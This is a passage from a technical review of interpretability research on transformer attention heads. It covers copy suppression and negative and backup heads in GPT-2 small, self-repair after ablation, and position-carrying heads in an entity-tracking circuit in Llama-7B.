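where $u_a$ is the unembedding vector of token $a$ and $m_b$ is the first MLP's output for token $b$. The first vector stands for the prediction at the query position, and the second for a token that the head could attend to. If the head looks for the predicted token, $M_{ab}$ should be largest when $a$ and $b$ are the same. This was true for 95.72% of the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens to choose from, such a match would almost never happen by chance.

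A simpler explanation to rule out is that head 10.7 might just match identical tokens, as a duplicate token head does. It would then attend from one "love" to an earlier "love" whatever the model was about to predict. This is plausible because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the unembedding vector of "love" is closely related to the vector that represents "love" as an input.

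As a control, McDougall and colleagues used the first MLP's output on both the query and key sides. This output represents the current token, not the predicted one, so a duplicate token head should match it well. The published version by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), also titled *Copy Suppression*, gives the median rank of the matching token for head 10.7 and for duplicate token head 3.0. Its vector for the current token also includes the original embedding.

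| Vector on the query side | Head 10.7 | Head 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| predicted token (unembedding) | 1 | 1,937 |
| current token (embedding and first MLP) | 79 | 2 |

Head 10.7 responds best to a prediction, while head 3.0 responds best to a token that is already there. Name movers do neither, and their best median rank across all the combinations tested was 561. Head 10.7's rank of 79 for identical tokens is still within the top 0.2% of the vocabulary, so it also has some tendency to match them, but this can't explain its much stronger response to predictions.

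These results show that the head's query can read the unembedding direction, but not how much the head relies on it in real text, where the residual stream at "and" also contains the current token, its position, the topic and much else.

### Keeping only copy suppression

To measure how much of head 10.7's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues edited the head's output in two ways to remove everything else.

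The first edit restricts what the head writes. The team kept only the part of each token's contribution to the head's output that lay along that token's own unembedding direction, and only when that part was negative. If the head attends to "love", it can then lower the logit of "love" but can't write in any other direction.

The second edit concerns where the head attends. The team used the logit lens to rank the tokens already in the text by how strongly the model predicted them as the next token. They kept the contributions from the top 5% and replaced the others with averages. With 200 tokens of context, the head could use about ten.

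They then compared the model's predictions with those of the unedited model, using the KL divergence. Their score is

$$\text{effect preserved} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{edited}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

where $\overline{D}_{\text{edited}}$ is the average divergence after the edits and $\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}$ is the average after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its mean. With both edits, the head kept 76.9% of its effect. It kept 81.1% with only the first edit and 95.2% with only the second. On the 1% of predictions where removing the head changes the most, both edits together preserved 88.1%.

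The 95.2% shows that the head gets most of its effect from tokens that the model is inclined to predict. It does not show that the prediction made the head attend to them, because the second edit does not change the query. The head still calculates its attention weights from the full residual stream, and the experimenters then discard the contributions from unlikely tokens.

If head 10.7 ignored predictions and attended to any rare noun connected with the topic, it would attend to "cocaine" in an article about drugs. "Cocaine" would also be a likely next word, so the head's contribution from it would pass the filter even though the prediction did not affect the query.

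The test is also not very selective. When McDougall and colleagues applied it to the heads in layers 9 to 11, head 10.7 scored highest on the two edits combined, but many other heads kept more than 50% of their effect under each edit separately. A high score on one edit alone is therefore only weak evidence that a head performs copy suppression.

### Recomputing attention from the prediction

A stricter test removes everything from the query except the prediction. For each token $T$ in the text, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention score using only the part of the residual stream that points along the token's unembedding direction:

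$$s_T = \frac{(\hat{u}_T^\top x)\;\hat{u}_T^\top W_{QK}\, k_T}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at the query position, $k_T$ is the vector at $T$, and $\hat{u}_T$ is the unembedding vector of $T$ scaled to length 1. The score for "love" then depends on the residual stream at "and" only through its component in the direction of "love". The head's output matrix was unchanged, so the result is comparable with the 95.2% from the filter, not with the 76.9%.

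The recalculated attention preserved only 25% of the head's effect. It failed most clearly on proper nouns. The real head attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the recalculated version did.

The team then replaced the single unembedding direction with the space spanned by the directions of $T$ and its close variants, so a prediction of "prison" could now draw attention to "prisons". They also used separate text to fit a scale and a constant for each token in the vocabulary, and applied them to that token's score. These two changes raised the result to 61%.

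| What determines the head's contribution from each token | Effect preserved |
| --- | --- |
| full query, likeliest 5% of tokens only | 95.2% |
| unembedding direction of the token alone | 25% |
| directions of the token and its variants, with fitted scales and constants | 61% |

Not all of the 61% is evidence for a signal in the query. A fitted constant raises or lowers a token's score by the same amount whatever the model is predicting, so if head 10.7 generally prefers names to function words, the constants can capture that preference. McDougall and colleagues do not report how much of the improvement came from the constants and how much from the variants.

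The 25% also doesn't mean that the prediction makes up a quarter of the signal, because removing the rest of the query may remove terms that normally keep the head from attending to irrelevant tokens. Those tokens would then draw attention away from "love" even if the signal for it were correct.

Further tests confirm that the unembedding direction is not enough to explain the head's attention. The team studied the predictions where the head was most useful, focusing on the two tokens it attended to most in each. Limiting the query to each token's unembedding direction often reduced the attention to that token. Limiting the key to the token's identity also reduced it, by a median of 0.09, compared with an average attention of 0.21. The fall was smaller, 0.06, when the key came from a run in which each position could attend only to itself and the start of the text.

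The part of the query perpendicular to the unembedding direction therefore matters, but McDougall and colleagues do not know what it represents. They argue that it probably does not serve a separate purpose, because it tended to matter most on the same prompts as the unembedding direction. The remaining failures also look like missed cases of copy suppression. Under the improved version, 57 of 6,000 predictions still differed clearly from the real model's, and in 39 of these the head attended most to a capitalised word. The head may be responding to something about names that a list of spelling variants does not capture.

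### How much the account explains depends on the measure

The KL divergence gives most weight to tokens to which the model assigns high probability. If the head changes the probability of the actual next word from 0.0002 to 0.0001, the divergence barely changes, but the loss on that word rises by 0.69. Copy suppression concerns likely tokens, so the KL divergence is a suitable measure for evaluating this account of the head.

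McDougall and colleagues also scored their two edits by loss. The average change in loss was 82% of what it should be, but errors can cancel in this average when an edit raises the loss too much on one word and too little on another. When the team counted the size of each error regardless of its sign, the edits explained only 45% of the head's effect. This rose to 73.3% for the 1% of predictions where the head influences loss most.

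Head 10.7 harms predictions almost as often as it helps them, because the repeated word is sometimes the right one, as on IOI prompts. Most other heads in layers 9 to 11 also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. McDougall and colleagues explain which token head 10.7 will suppress when it is active, but they acknowledge that their account doesn't explain precisely when or how strongly it does so.

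### Why such heads might form

McDougall and colleagues suggest three reasons why training might produce negative heads, and present all three as speculation.

One possible explanation for copy suppression heads is that they prevent overconfidence. Once a model gives a word a probability of 99%, raising that probability further reduces the loss very little if the word is correct but increases the loss a lot if the word is wrong. Most heads make GPT-2 small's predictions more concentrated, whereas head 10.7 spreads them out more than any other head. It also reduces the team's measure of overconfidence. The team writes that removing the head makes the model underconfident, but these results imply the opposite, so the statement may be a slip. Better calibration could still be a side effect of copy suppression rather than the reason it developed.

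Another possibility is that the heads correct crude copying by earlier layers. Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early layers may learn to predict them again almost everywhere. Later heads could then learn to remove the copies that don't fit, such as a second "love" after "All's fair in love and". If so, suppression should develop together with copying or after it. Dahiya and Blondin found that order in Pythia, where some heads copied the repeated name before head 8.9 learned to attend to it. However, they did not test whether 8.9's query responds to a prediction, so 8.9 may not be a copy suppression head.

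The third theory depends on the shared embedding matrix. When a model uses the same vectors for input and output, each token's embedding already favours predicting that token again, as in "and and". Negative heads could counteract this tendency. But they also occur in Pythia models, which have separate input and output matrices, so the theory can't be the whole explanation. It might explain why the strongest examples the team found were in GPT-2 small and in Stanford's versions of it.

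The exceptions among function words do not help us choose between the theories. Their unembedding vectors are shorter than average, which could mean fewer overconfident predictions and less tendency to repeat the current token. Seeing "of" once is also weak evidence about whether it will appear again, so there is less naive copying to correct. The reason a head first formed may also differ from what it does after training.

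### Copy suppression in other models

In GPT-2 medium, McDougall and colleagues repeated the weight test with the unembedding on the query side. The two heads that stood out most were among the model's three most negative heads on the IOI task. This is direct evidence that other heads' queries can read a prediction, although the team did not repeat the tests on ordinary text.

For other models, the evidence comes from the heads' outputs. Earlier research had found "anti-induction" heads, which respond to a repeated sequence by lowering the score of the token that came next the first time. Copy suppression would explain them. An induction head would predict the token, and a later head would respond by attending back to the token and lowering its score. Across GPT-2, Pythia and other small models, heads that lowered the score of the right name on IOI prompts also tended to lower the score of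 the right token in repeated random sequences. Head 10.7 ranked highest on both tasks. The comparison included a Pythia model with more than 6 billion parameters. Because the same heads suppress tokens in two unrelated tasks, an explanation specific to names is unlikely.

The 2024 version also tested Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Both models have copy suppression heads, such as 26.28 in the smaller and 30.24 in the larger, but individual heads had much weaker effects. The effects were weaker still on IOI prompts, where the heads did not divide clearly into positive and negative ones. McDougall and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the behaviour over more heads and may perform the IOI task differently. They measured the heads' direct effects on the logits but did not test their queries, so it is unknown whether a prediction affects where these heads attend.

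### Facts against context

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also matter when a prompt contradicts what the model has learned. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can answer "Google" from the context or "Apple" from what it learned in training. It ranked the word from the context higher on 96% of the prompts.

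Heads 10.7 and 11.10 supplied about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution against the context's word. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit rather than raising the logit of "Apple". Removing both heads reduced the share of prompts on which the fact won from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying both heads' attention to "Google" by five instead raised that share to 50%. In Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

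Copy suppression predicts this. The word from the context starts to catch up with the fact after the fifth layer, so by layer 10 the model is usually about to copy it. On this account, the heads would suppress a true word just as readily if the model were about to repeat it, so they do not favour facts as such.

However, Ortu and colleagues did not show that a signal in the query caused head 10.7 to attend to "Google". They changed the attention weights after the softmax, which bypasses the query. A direct test would remove the prediction of "Google" from the head's query, leave the rest of the processing unchanged, and check whether the head still attended to that word.

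*Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* confirmed in GPT-2 that the competition takes place mostly in later layers and depends on a small group of specialised heads. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the results in GPT-2 and Pythia but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. This is consistent with the weaker copy suppression heads in Llama-2.

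### Suppression without a prediction to read

A head can suppress what another head copies even if it does not respond to a prediction. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two attention heads and no MLPs to sort lists of ten numbers. The model reads the unsorted list, then writes the numbers in increasing order.

With some training datasets, one head learned to copy numbers of every size and the other learned to lower the scores of the numbers it attended to. The two heads had similar QK matrices, so they attended to mostly the same numbers, the ones in the list larger than the current number. Urdshals and Urdshals called the second head a copy suppression head because its weights look like those of head 10.7.

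But the two heads are in the same layer, so neither receives the other's output. The copying head's prediction therefore can't enter the suppressing head's query, although it can in GPT-2. Both heads must use the current number to determine where to attend. The third step of McDougall and colleagues' account occurs in this model but the second does not, so a head that attends to the copied token and lowers its score may have no prediction in its query.

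Suppression can also increase the model's confidence. Removing the suppressing head did not change the model's accuracy, but it slightly increased the loss and made the predictions less concentrated. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that suppression reduces confidence when the copying head is often wrong and increases it when that head is usually right.

Whether the suppressing head formed depended on how the numbers in the training lists were spaced. For lists with similar average gaps, one head became almost inactive when the gaps varied little, and suppression appeared when they varied somewhat more. When they varied a lot, the two heads divided the range of numbers between them and both copied. It is unclear what property of ordinary text would correspond to this spacing.

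### Questions with "not"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, studied another case in which a model has to avoid an answer. They compared pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", mostly in Gemma 3 12B. The effect they found was closer to that of S-inhibition heads on name movers than to copy suppression, in which a head should respond to the second question by attending to the source of the unwanted answer and lowering that answer's score.

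Some heads retrieve "Madrid" by attending to tokens such as "Spain", and under negation they attend to these tokens less. Head 31.13's attention to them fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17.2% when it wrongly repeated the original answer. In further tests, changes in attention weights mattered more here than changes in the information at the attended tokens. Other heads and MLP neurons supported alternatives, such as another city.

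The evidence for a query signal is indirect. Yoon and colleagues averaged the difference that negation makes to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Subtracting this vector at the last token of negated prompts restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. It also moved the outputs of later attention layers at that position towards those for the question without "not".

Since this change comes after all the other tokens, it must have acted through the last token's query, or through that token's key and value if the heads attended to it. The team did not separate these routes or patch the query of an individual head such as 31.13. They tested the affected components together on 612 factual questions. With the negation vector removed throughout the answer, the model gave its original answer 56.6% of the time. This fell to 17.4% when they reset five attention heads and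 256 MLP neurons to their values from the normal negated run. Much of the vector's effect therefore passes through these components, but some of it passes through the neurons, which have no queries.

Head 31.13 contributes little on its own. Restoring the information it normally takes from the answer tokens moved the preference between the two answers only 0.8% of the way back to its value without negation. Restoring all five heads moved it 21.4% of the way, compared with 2.1% for randomly chosen heads. Some of the five heads attend to words such as "capital" and support the category of the answer, so the 21.4% does not measure the suppression of "Madrid" alone.

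## How negative and backup heads respond to the name movers

GPT-2 small's three name movers write most of the evidence for "Mary", but when Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a single sentence template, setting the heads' outputs to zero instead of their average. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%.

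Researchers call this self-repair: after an experimenter removes a component, later components change in ways that make up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

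### Which heads compensate

After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues repeated their search for heads that directly affect the logits. They selected eight heads that had an effect above 2% and no other role in the circuit, and called them backup name movers. Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers even before the removal. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours S1, and 9.7 attends to S2 and lowers the logit of the name there.

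Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't be responding to the name movers through their queries. They are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, so they never receive the name movers' output.

The negative heads changed too. Both wrote less strongly against Mary, and 10.7 even began to favour her over John.

Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were removed. To test whether this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each group separately.

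### Opposite responses to the same name

McDougall and colleagues explain self-repair through the queries of these later heads. After a name mover writes "Mary" at END, heads in layers 10 and 11 compute their queries from a vector that contains this output. The negative and backup heads respond to it in opposite ways.

| Type of head | When name movers copy "Mary" | Effect of attending to Mary | When name movers are removed |
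| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| negative | attends to her more | lowers her logit | attends less, so lowers it less |
| backup | attends to her less | raises her logit | attends more, so raises it more |

Both responses raise Mary's logit when the name movers are removed. The negative heads do copy suppression, so they suppress Mary less when the name movers are no longer predicting it. The backup heads' response is more like S-inhibition, except that they avoid the name that has already been copied.

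McDougall and colleagues looked for this pattern in the weights by chaining two heads together:

$$M_{ab} = m_a^\top W_{OV}^\top W_{QK}\, m_b$$

Here $m_a$ is the first MLP's output for name $a$, $W_{OV}$ is the OV matrix of a name mover, and $W_{QK}$ is the QK matrix of a later head. When the name mover attends to name $a$, it writes $W_{OV}m_a$, and $M_{ab}$ is the effect of that output on the later head's score for name $b$. This applies the matrix product from the query composition score to particular names.

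The team calculated the matrix for the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. They ranked each diagonal entry, where the copied name and the attended name are the same, among the 141 entries in its column, and took the median rank. A median near 1 means that copying a name makes the later head attend more to that name, and a median near 141 means that it makes the head attend less to it. An unrelated pair of heads should have a median of about 71. The medians were towards 1 for the negative heads and towards 141 for the backup heads.

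This calculation leaves out everything else at END, so it can't show how much the later heads depend on the name movers in a real prompt.

### Replacing the name movers' input

McDougall and colleagues tested this dependence in the negative heads. They replaced the input that each head receives from the name movers with the corresponding activation from a prompt with three unrelated names, then measured the head's attention to the IO minus its attention to S1. The average difference was only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10, so the heads attended almost equally to Mary and John.

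The S-inhibition signal was still present at END in this experiment, but it gave the negative heads almost no preference between the names. The negative heads therefore depend on the S-inhibition heads mainly through the name movers, whose output already contains the chosen name. This fits Tigges and colleagues' finding that Pythia's copy suppression heads don't rely on the S-inhibition heads' output.

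McDougall and colleagues also calculated how much of the self-repair each later head supplies. If a head contributes $x_c$ to the logit difference normally and $y_c$ after the removal, its share is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

with the sum taken over all components after the name movers. The two negative heads together supplied 39%. They attribute nearly all of this to copy suppression, because the negative heads' preference for Mary comes almost entirely from the name movers. But the 39% measures how much these heads' output changes, not how much of the change a simple prediction of "Mary" would cause.

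### The signal outside the unembedding direction

In the simplest version of copy suppression, a negative head responds to the part of the name movers' output that raises Mary's logit. McDougall and colleagues tested this by splitting the output $c$ of a name mover into two parts:

$$c = (\hat{u}^\top c)\,\hat{u} + c_\perp$$

where $\hat{u}$ is Mary's unembedding direction, scaled to length 1. The first part directly raises Mary's logit, and $c_\perp$ is everything else the head writes.

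They then measured head 10.7's preference for Mary over John as $q^\top W_{QK}(k_{IO} - k_{S1})$, where $q$ is the residual stream at END and $k_{IO}$ and $k_{S1}$ are the streams at the two names. As expected, heads 9.6 and 9.9 contributed most to this difference on the query side. But for both heads, the part of the output perpendicular to Mary's unembedding direction contributed slightly more than the part along it.

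In another experiment, the team added multiples of head 9.9's output to the input of a later head's query and left everything else unchanged. The negative heads' attention scores for Mary rose as the multiple grew. They also rose when the team added only the part of the output along the unembedding direction, or only the part perpendicular to it. So the negative heads respond both to the prediction of "Mary" and to something else in 9.9's output.

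The backup heads' attention to Mary doesn't seem to depend on whether the model is already predicting her. Adding more of 9.9's output should make them attend less to Mary, but adding only its unembedding part did not consistently do so. When the team removed the unembedding part of the name movers' and 10.7's contributions to later queries, with normalisation held fixed, most backup heads favoured Mary about as much as before.

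This is compatible with the chained matrix, because $W_{OV}m_a$ includes the perpendicular part. A name mover can write a name's identity in more than one direction, and a later head can read it from a direction that has little effect on the logits. McDougall and colleagues did not work out what the perpendicular part contains. It could include the name's position as well as its identity, because the matrix tests only the names.

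### Whether backup heads switch on

A removal experiment can't show whether backup heads stay inactive until the name movers fail, as the word "backup" suggests. It measures the heads only with and without the name movers. A head that switches on after a failure could give the same two measurements as one that always responds in proportion to the name movers' output.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore changed the name movers' output gradually. They paired prompts that exchange the two names, and moved the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 along the line between their values on the two prompts. Their scale, $\lambda$, is 1 for the normal output, 0 for the midpoint, which favours neither name, and −1 for the output from the other prompt. At each setting they measured a later head's contribution to the right answer by replacing its output with the one from the partner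 prompt. They fitted

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

to each of ten heads in layers 10 and 11, using 300 pairs of prompts. The constant "own" is what the head contributes at the midpoint. A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the head contributes more as the name movers contribute less.

Seven of the ten heads had a clear slope and a roughly linear response, and all seven slopes were negative. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest, −0.886, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.127. The slopes of backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 were indistinguishable from zero. Name mover 10.0 had a slope of −0.055, so it partly acts as a backup for name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Makelov and colleagues found the same tendency in 10.0's query, where the name those two heads had written lowered the IO's score.

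Head 11.10 was an exception, with a curved response. When Ahmad and colleagues set 10.7 along with the name movers, the curve became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. Much of the name movers' effect on 11.10 therefore depends on 10.7, which changes the prediction before it reaches 11.10.

Across the ten heads, the size of the slope also had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the query composition score from the two name movers, which is computed from the weights. The correlations for key and value composition were about −0.25, not distinguishable from zero with so few heads. This is good evidence that the name movers affect these later heads through the later heads' queries, though we can't tell from ten heads in one model how general the relationship is.

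Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that is always present. For the heads with clear slopes, the evidence supports this better than the idea that the heads switch on only after a removal. Their linear fits also predicted the responses at two intermediate settings that they had left out of the fit, although many smooth curves would too. Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant, but in their own figures these heads contribute 0.57 before any name movers are removed, and their response grew as more were removed.

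The ten slopes add up to −1.30. The two negative heads account for about 71% of that total, compared with 39% in McDougall and colleagues' removal experiment. The two figures need not agree, because the slopes include the heads' effects on one another, while the 39% counts only direct effects. Still, the large gap is a reason not to treat 39% as a fixed property of the model.

### Self-repair without a query

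Self-repair also occurs outside the IOI task. In several model families, Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of single attention heads with outputs from unrelated text. In Pythia-1B, they averaged the results over a million tokens of its training data. Later components partly made up for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but the amount of repair varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes they overcorrected, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

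Some of this repair involves no later head at all. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides it by a smaller scale and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the removal, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

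The IOI measure is less sensitive to rescaling because it is a difference between two logits. Rescaling a logit difference of 3.56 by 2% adds only 0.07. Gong and colleagues also repeated their removals with the normalisation scales fixed at their usual values. The documented backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so most of that growth does not come from rescaling.

Rushing and Nanda found that MLP neurons also contribute to self-repair. Some neurons normally counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed. A small set of neurons produces most of this effect on any one prompt, but the set changes between prompts. These neurons have a similar effect to the negative heads, but they have no queries. Self-repair after a head is removed is therefore not evidence of query composition unless an experiment shows that the repair depends on a later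 head's queries.

The cause of self-repair is unclear. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, also show self-repair, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

### Removing the groups together

If name movers, backup heads and negative heads respond to one another, the effect of removing several of them together should not equal the sum of their separate effects. In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) tested how well simple models could predict the effect of removing subsets of these 13 heads from GPT-2 small. Erramilli trained each model on 160 subsets, then used it to predict the average fall in logit difference for 320 new ones, each containing 4 to 10 heads.

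A model that gave every head a fixed effect was wrong by 0.486 on average. One that counted the heads removed from each group and allowed for interactions between the groups was wrong by 0.395. Keeping only the interaction between name movers and negative heads worked just as well, at 0.394. We would expect this interaction from copy suppression, since removing the name movers can't release the negative heads' suppression if those heads have been removed too. But the result does not show that this interaction alone explains why the heads' effects don't simply add up.

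The averages also hide large differences between prompts. Erramilli asked which set of heads would lower the logit difference by a chosen amount, such as 1, with the smallest average error on individual prompts. Even the true average effect of every set was enough to identify the best one in only 3 of 30 cases. Removing one set might lower the difference by about 1 on every prompt, while removing another might lower it by 0 on some and 2 on others.

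### How self-repair distorts the size of a query link

Self-repair can make a query link look weaker than it is if heads after the receiver compensate. This happens in path patching from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, because every component after the name movers recomputes its output. When the name movers copy "Mary" less, the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. If the name movers' own contribution to the logit difference falls by 3 and the later heads make up 1.5, the logit difference falls by only 1.5, and the link appears half as strong as it is.

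The name movers' attention is a more reliable measure of that link, because most of the repair happens after the name movers attend. Repair can still affect this measure, since head 10.0 also responds to the name movers in layer 9. An experimenter can instead hold the later heads at their normal outputs and compare the result with that of an ordinary patch. The difference is an estimate of how much those heads compensate.

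The later heads' response also depends on the value that replaces a name mover's output. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, mean ablation puts both 9.6 and 9.9 close to the neutral point on the median pair of prompts. But for 9.6, 40% of pairs fall outside the range between the normal and opposite outputs, compared with 8% for 9.9. Mean ablation therefore removes the signal on some prompts and overshoots on others.

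Links into the backup heads are easy to miss because removing one of these heads from the intact model has little effect. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of removing each one alone, and this ranking identified the eight backup heads with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed raised the score to 0.94. When the team instead started by removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score averaged 0.40. The method therefore finds the backups only if the experimenter already knows which heads they back up.

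## Position signals in the queries of an entity-tracking circuit

In the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads only have to steer the name movers away from one of two names. With seven possible answers, ruling out one would still leave six. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a task with seven possible answers in Llama-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each. They found heads that pass the right answer's position in a list to the heads that copy the answer.

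### Objects in boxes

Each prompt puts seven objects in boxes labeled with random letters, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. A shortened version puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, using phrases like "the pot is in Box Y". It ends with "Box Y contains the", and the correct next word is "pot". Researchers call this task entity tracking, although no object moves in these prompts. Llama-7B is right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven objects.

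The list gives each object before its label, while the question gives the label first, so an induction head can't find the answer by continuing a repeated sequence. The model computes the key at "pot" before it reads "Box Y", so a query for "Y" has nothing to match there. The key can, however, encode that "pot" is the second object. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) similarly argues that a model can't retrieve an item by its partner's name if the partner comes later in the text.

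### From the label to the object

Prakash and colleagues worked backwards from the answer using path patching on 300 prompts. The new prompts had random objects, labels and questions. They found four groups of heads, which act on the shortened prompt as follows.

| Heads | Act at | Attend to | Pass on | Affect the next group's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 structure readers | "Y" in the list | the words around it | unknown | values |
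| 20 position detectors | "Y" in the question | "Y" in the list | the object's place | values |
| 7 position transmitters | the last token | "Y" in the question | the object's place | queries |
| 40 value fetchers | the last token | "pot" | "pot" | – |

The position detectors find the earlier copy of the label, much as duplicate token heads find the first "John". The position transmitters then carry the result to the last token, where the value fetchers, the counterparts of the name movers, compute their queries.

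The group sizes add up to 72, but the circuit contains only 67 different heads, because four of them act at more than one position. Head 11.23, for example, is a structure reader, a position detector and a position transmitter.

When the team replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit matched the full model's 66% accuracy. Random circuits of the same size scored 0%, below guessing, presumably because they no longer predicted any of the listed objects. The team also removed each group of heads from the full model and from the circuit.

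| Group removed | Full model | Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 66% | 66% |
| value fetchers | 19% | 0% |
| position transmitters | 23% | 2% |
| position detectors | 4% | 2% |
| structure readers | 58% | 46% |

Removing seven position transmitters lowers the full model's accuracy by about two thirds. The full model is still more accurate without them than the circuit is, so heads outside the circuit must do some of the same work. They may do it all the time, or only after other heads are removed, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

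The first link is the weakest, since removing the structure readers lowers the full model's accuracy by only eight points. One reason may be that no structure reader comes before layer 8, while eight of the 20 position detectors are in layer 8 or earlier, so those eight can't receive anything from the structure readers. Much of the position information must therefore come from somewhere else.

### Separating place, label and object

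A position transmitter could carry the object's place, the label "Y" or the word "pot". To tell these apart, the team built three sets of prompt pairs. For each pair, they copied heads' outputs from the second prompt into a run on the first and checked the answer. For example, the first prompt might list the same document, pot and cross as before but ask about Box X, while the second might list a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C.

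| Information tested | Box in the second prompt's question | Answer if the heads carry it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| object | B | cup |
| label | Y | pot |
| place | C | cross |

In the last row, "cross" is the third object in the first prompt, as "computer" is in the second. It is not the right answer to the first prompt, and it does not appear in the second. In the label test, the second prompt's question is about a box that is not in that prompt's list, so there is no matching position to pass on.

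Within each group, the team trained a mask to select the heads whose copied outputs best produced each of these answers. All 40 value fetchers carried the object. Five of the seven position transmitters and 14 of the 20 position detectors carried its position. The structure readers did not clearly carry any of the three.

To find out what "place" means here, the team varied the second prompt and again copied the outputs of the position transmitters. The table shows how often the model gave the target answer.

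| Change to the second prompt | Target answer given |
| --- | --- |
| extra words between the object and its box | 38% |
| irrelevant text at the start | 35% |
| an extra object and box at the end | 31% |
| an extra object and box at the start | 25% |
| three extra box labels before the right object | 20% |
| none, but the target is the wrong object | 16% |

Irrelevant text makes little difference, so the signal does not count tokens. When an extra object is added at the start, the target ignores it. In the team's example, the question concerns the fifth object of eight, but the target is the fourth object of the first prompt. If the signal counts objects from the start, it should point to the fifth, and the model should give the target less often. An extra object at the end would not change this count, and it has a smaller effect. Prakash and colleagues therefore suggest that the model numbers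 the object-box pairs from the start. Mentioning three empty boxes also disrupts the signal, so the count may include labels that have no object.

Even the best of these percentages is well below half, although a model unaffected by the copied signal would seldom give the target, since it is never the right answer to the first prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the evidence for a purely positional mechanism in this setting as having low faithfulness. The heads carry some information about position, but these tests don't show that the value fetchers use only position.

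### Whether the signal enters the value fetchers' queries

Prakash and colleagues describe the last link as query composition, but they do not report separate results for the value fetchers' queries, keys and values. The order of the tokens supplies most of the missing evidence. The position transmitters write at the last token, which comes after every object, so they can't change the keys or values at "pot". They can change how a value fetcher divides its attention among the objects only through its query, either directly or via the MLPs in between.

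The claim that the query receives the object's place is a further inference from two experiments combined. The path patching prompts changed the objects, the labels and the question at once, so they show that the link matters but not what information it carries. The position test shows what information the transmitters carry, but it replaces their whole output, which can also affect the answer by other routes. A direct test would put the signal for "third" into the value fetchers' queries alone and check whether their attention moved to "cross".

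The team tested the order of events by stopping all heads at the last token from attending to one earlier position, then lifting the block layer by layer. The last token needed information from the label in the question, which it collected in earlier layers, and from the right object, which it collected in later ones. Blocking a random position did no harm. This is consistent with a position signal arriving before the value fetchers use it, though the experiment doesn't separate effects on queries from effects on values.

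### What fine-tuning changes

The team compared Llama-7B with three versions that had been trained further (fine-tuned). Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations with users. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on arithmetic, Goat through small added matrices (LoRA) and FLoat by changing all its weights. The last column shows the accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit when the team kept the same heads in each model.

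| Model | Full model | Llama-7B's circuit |
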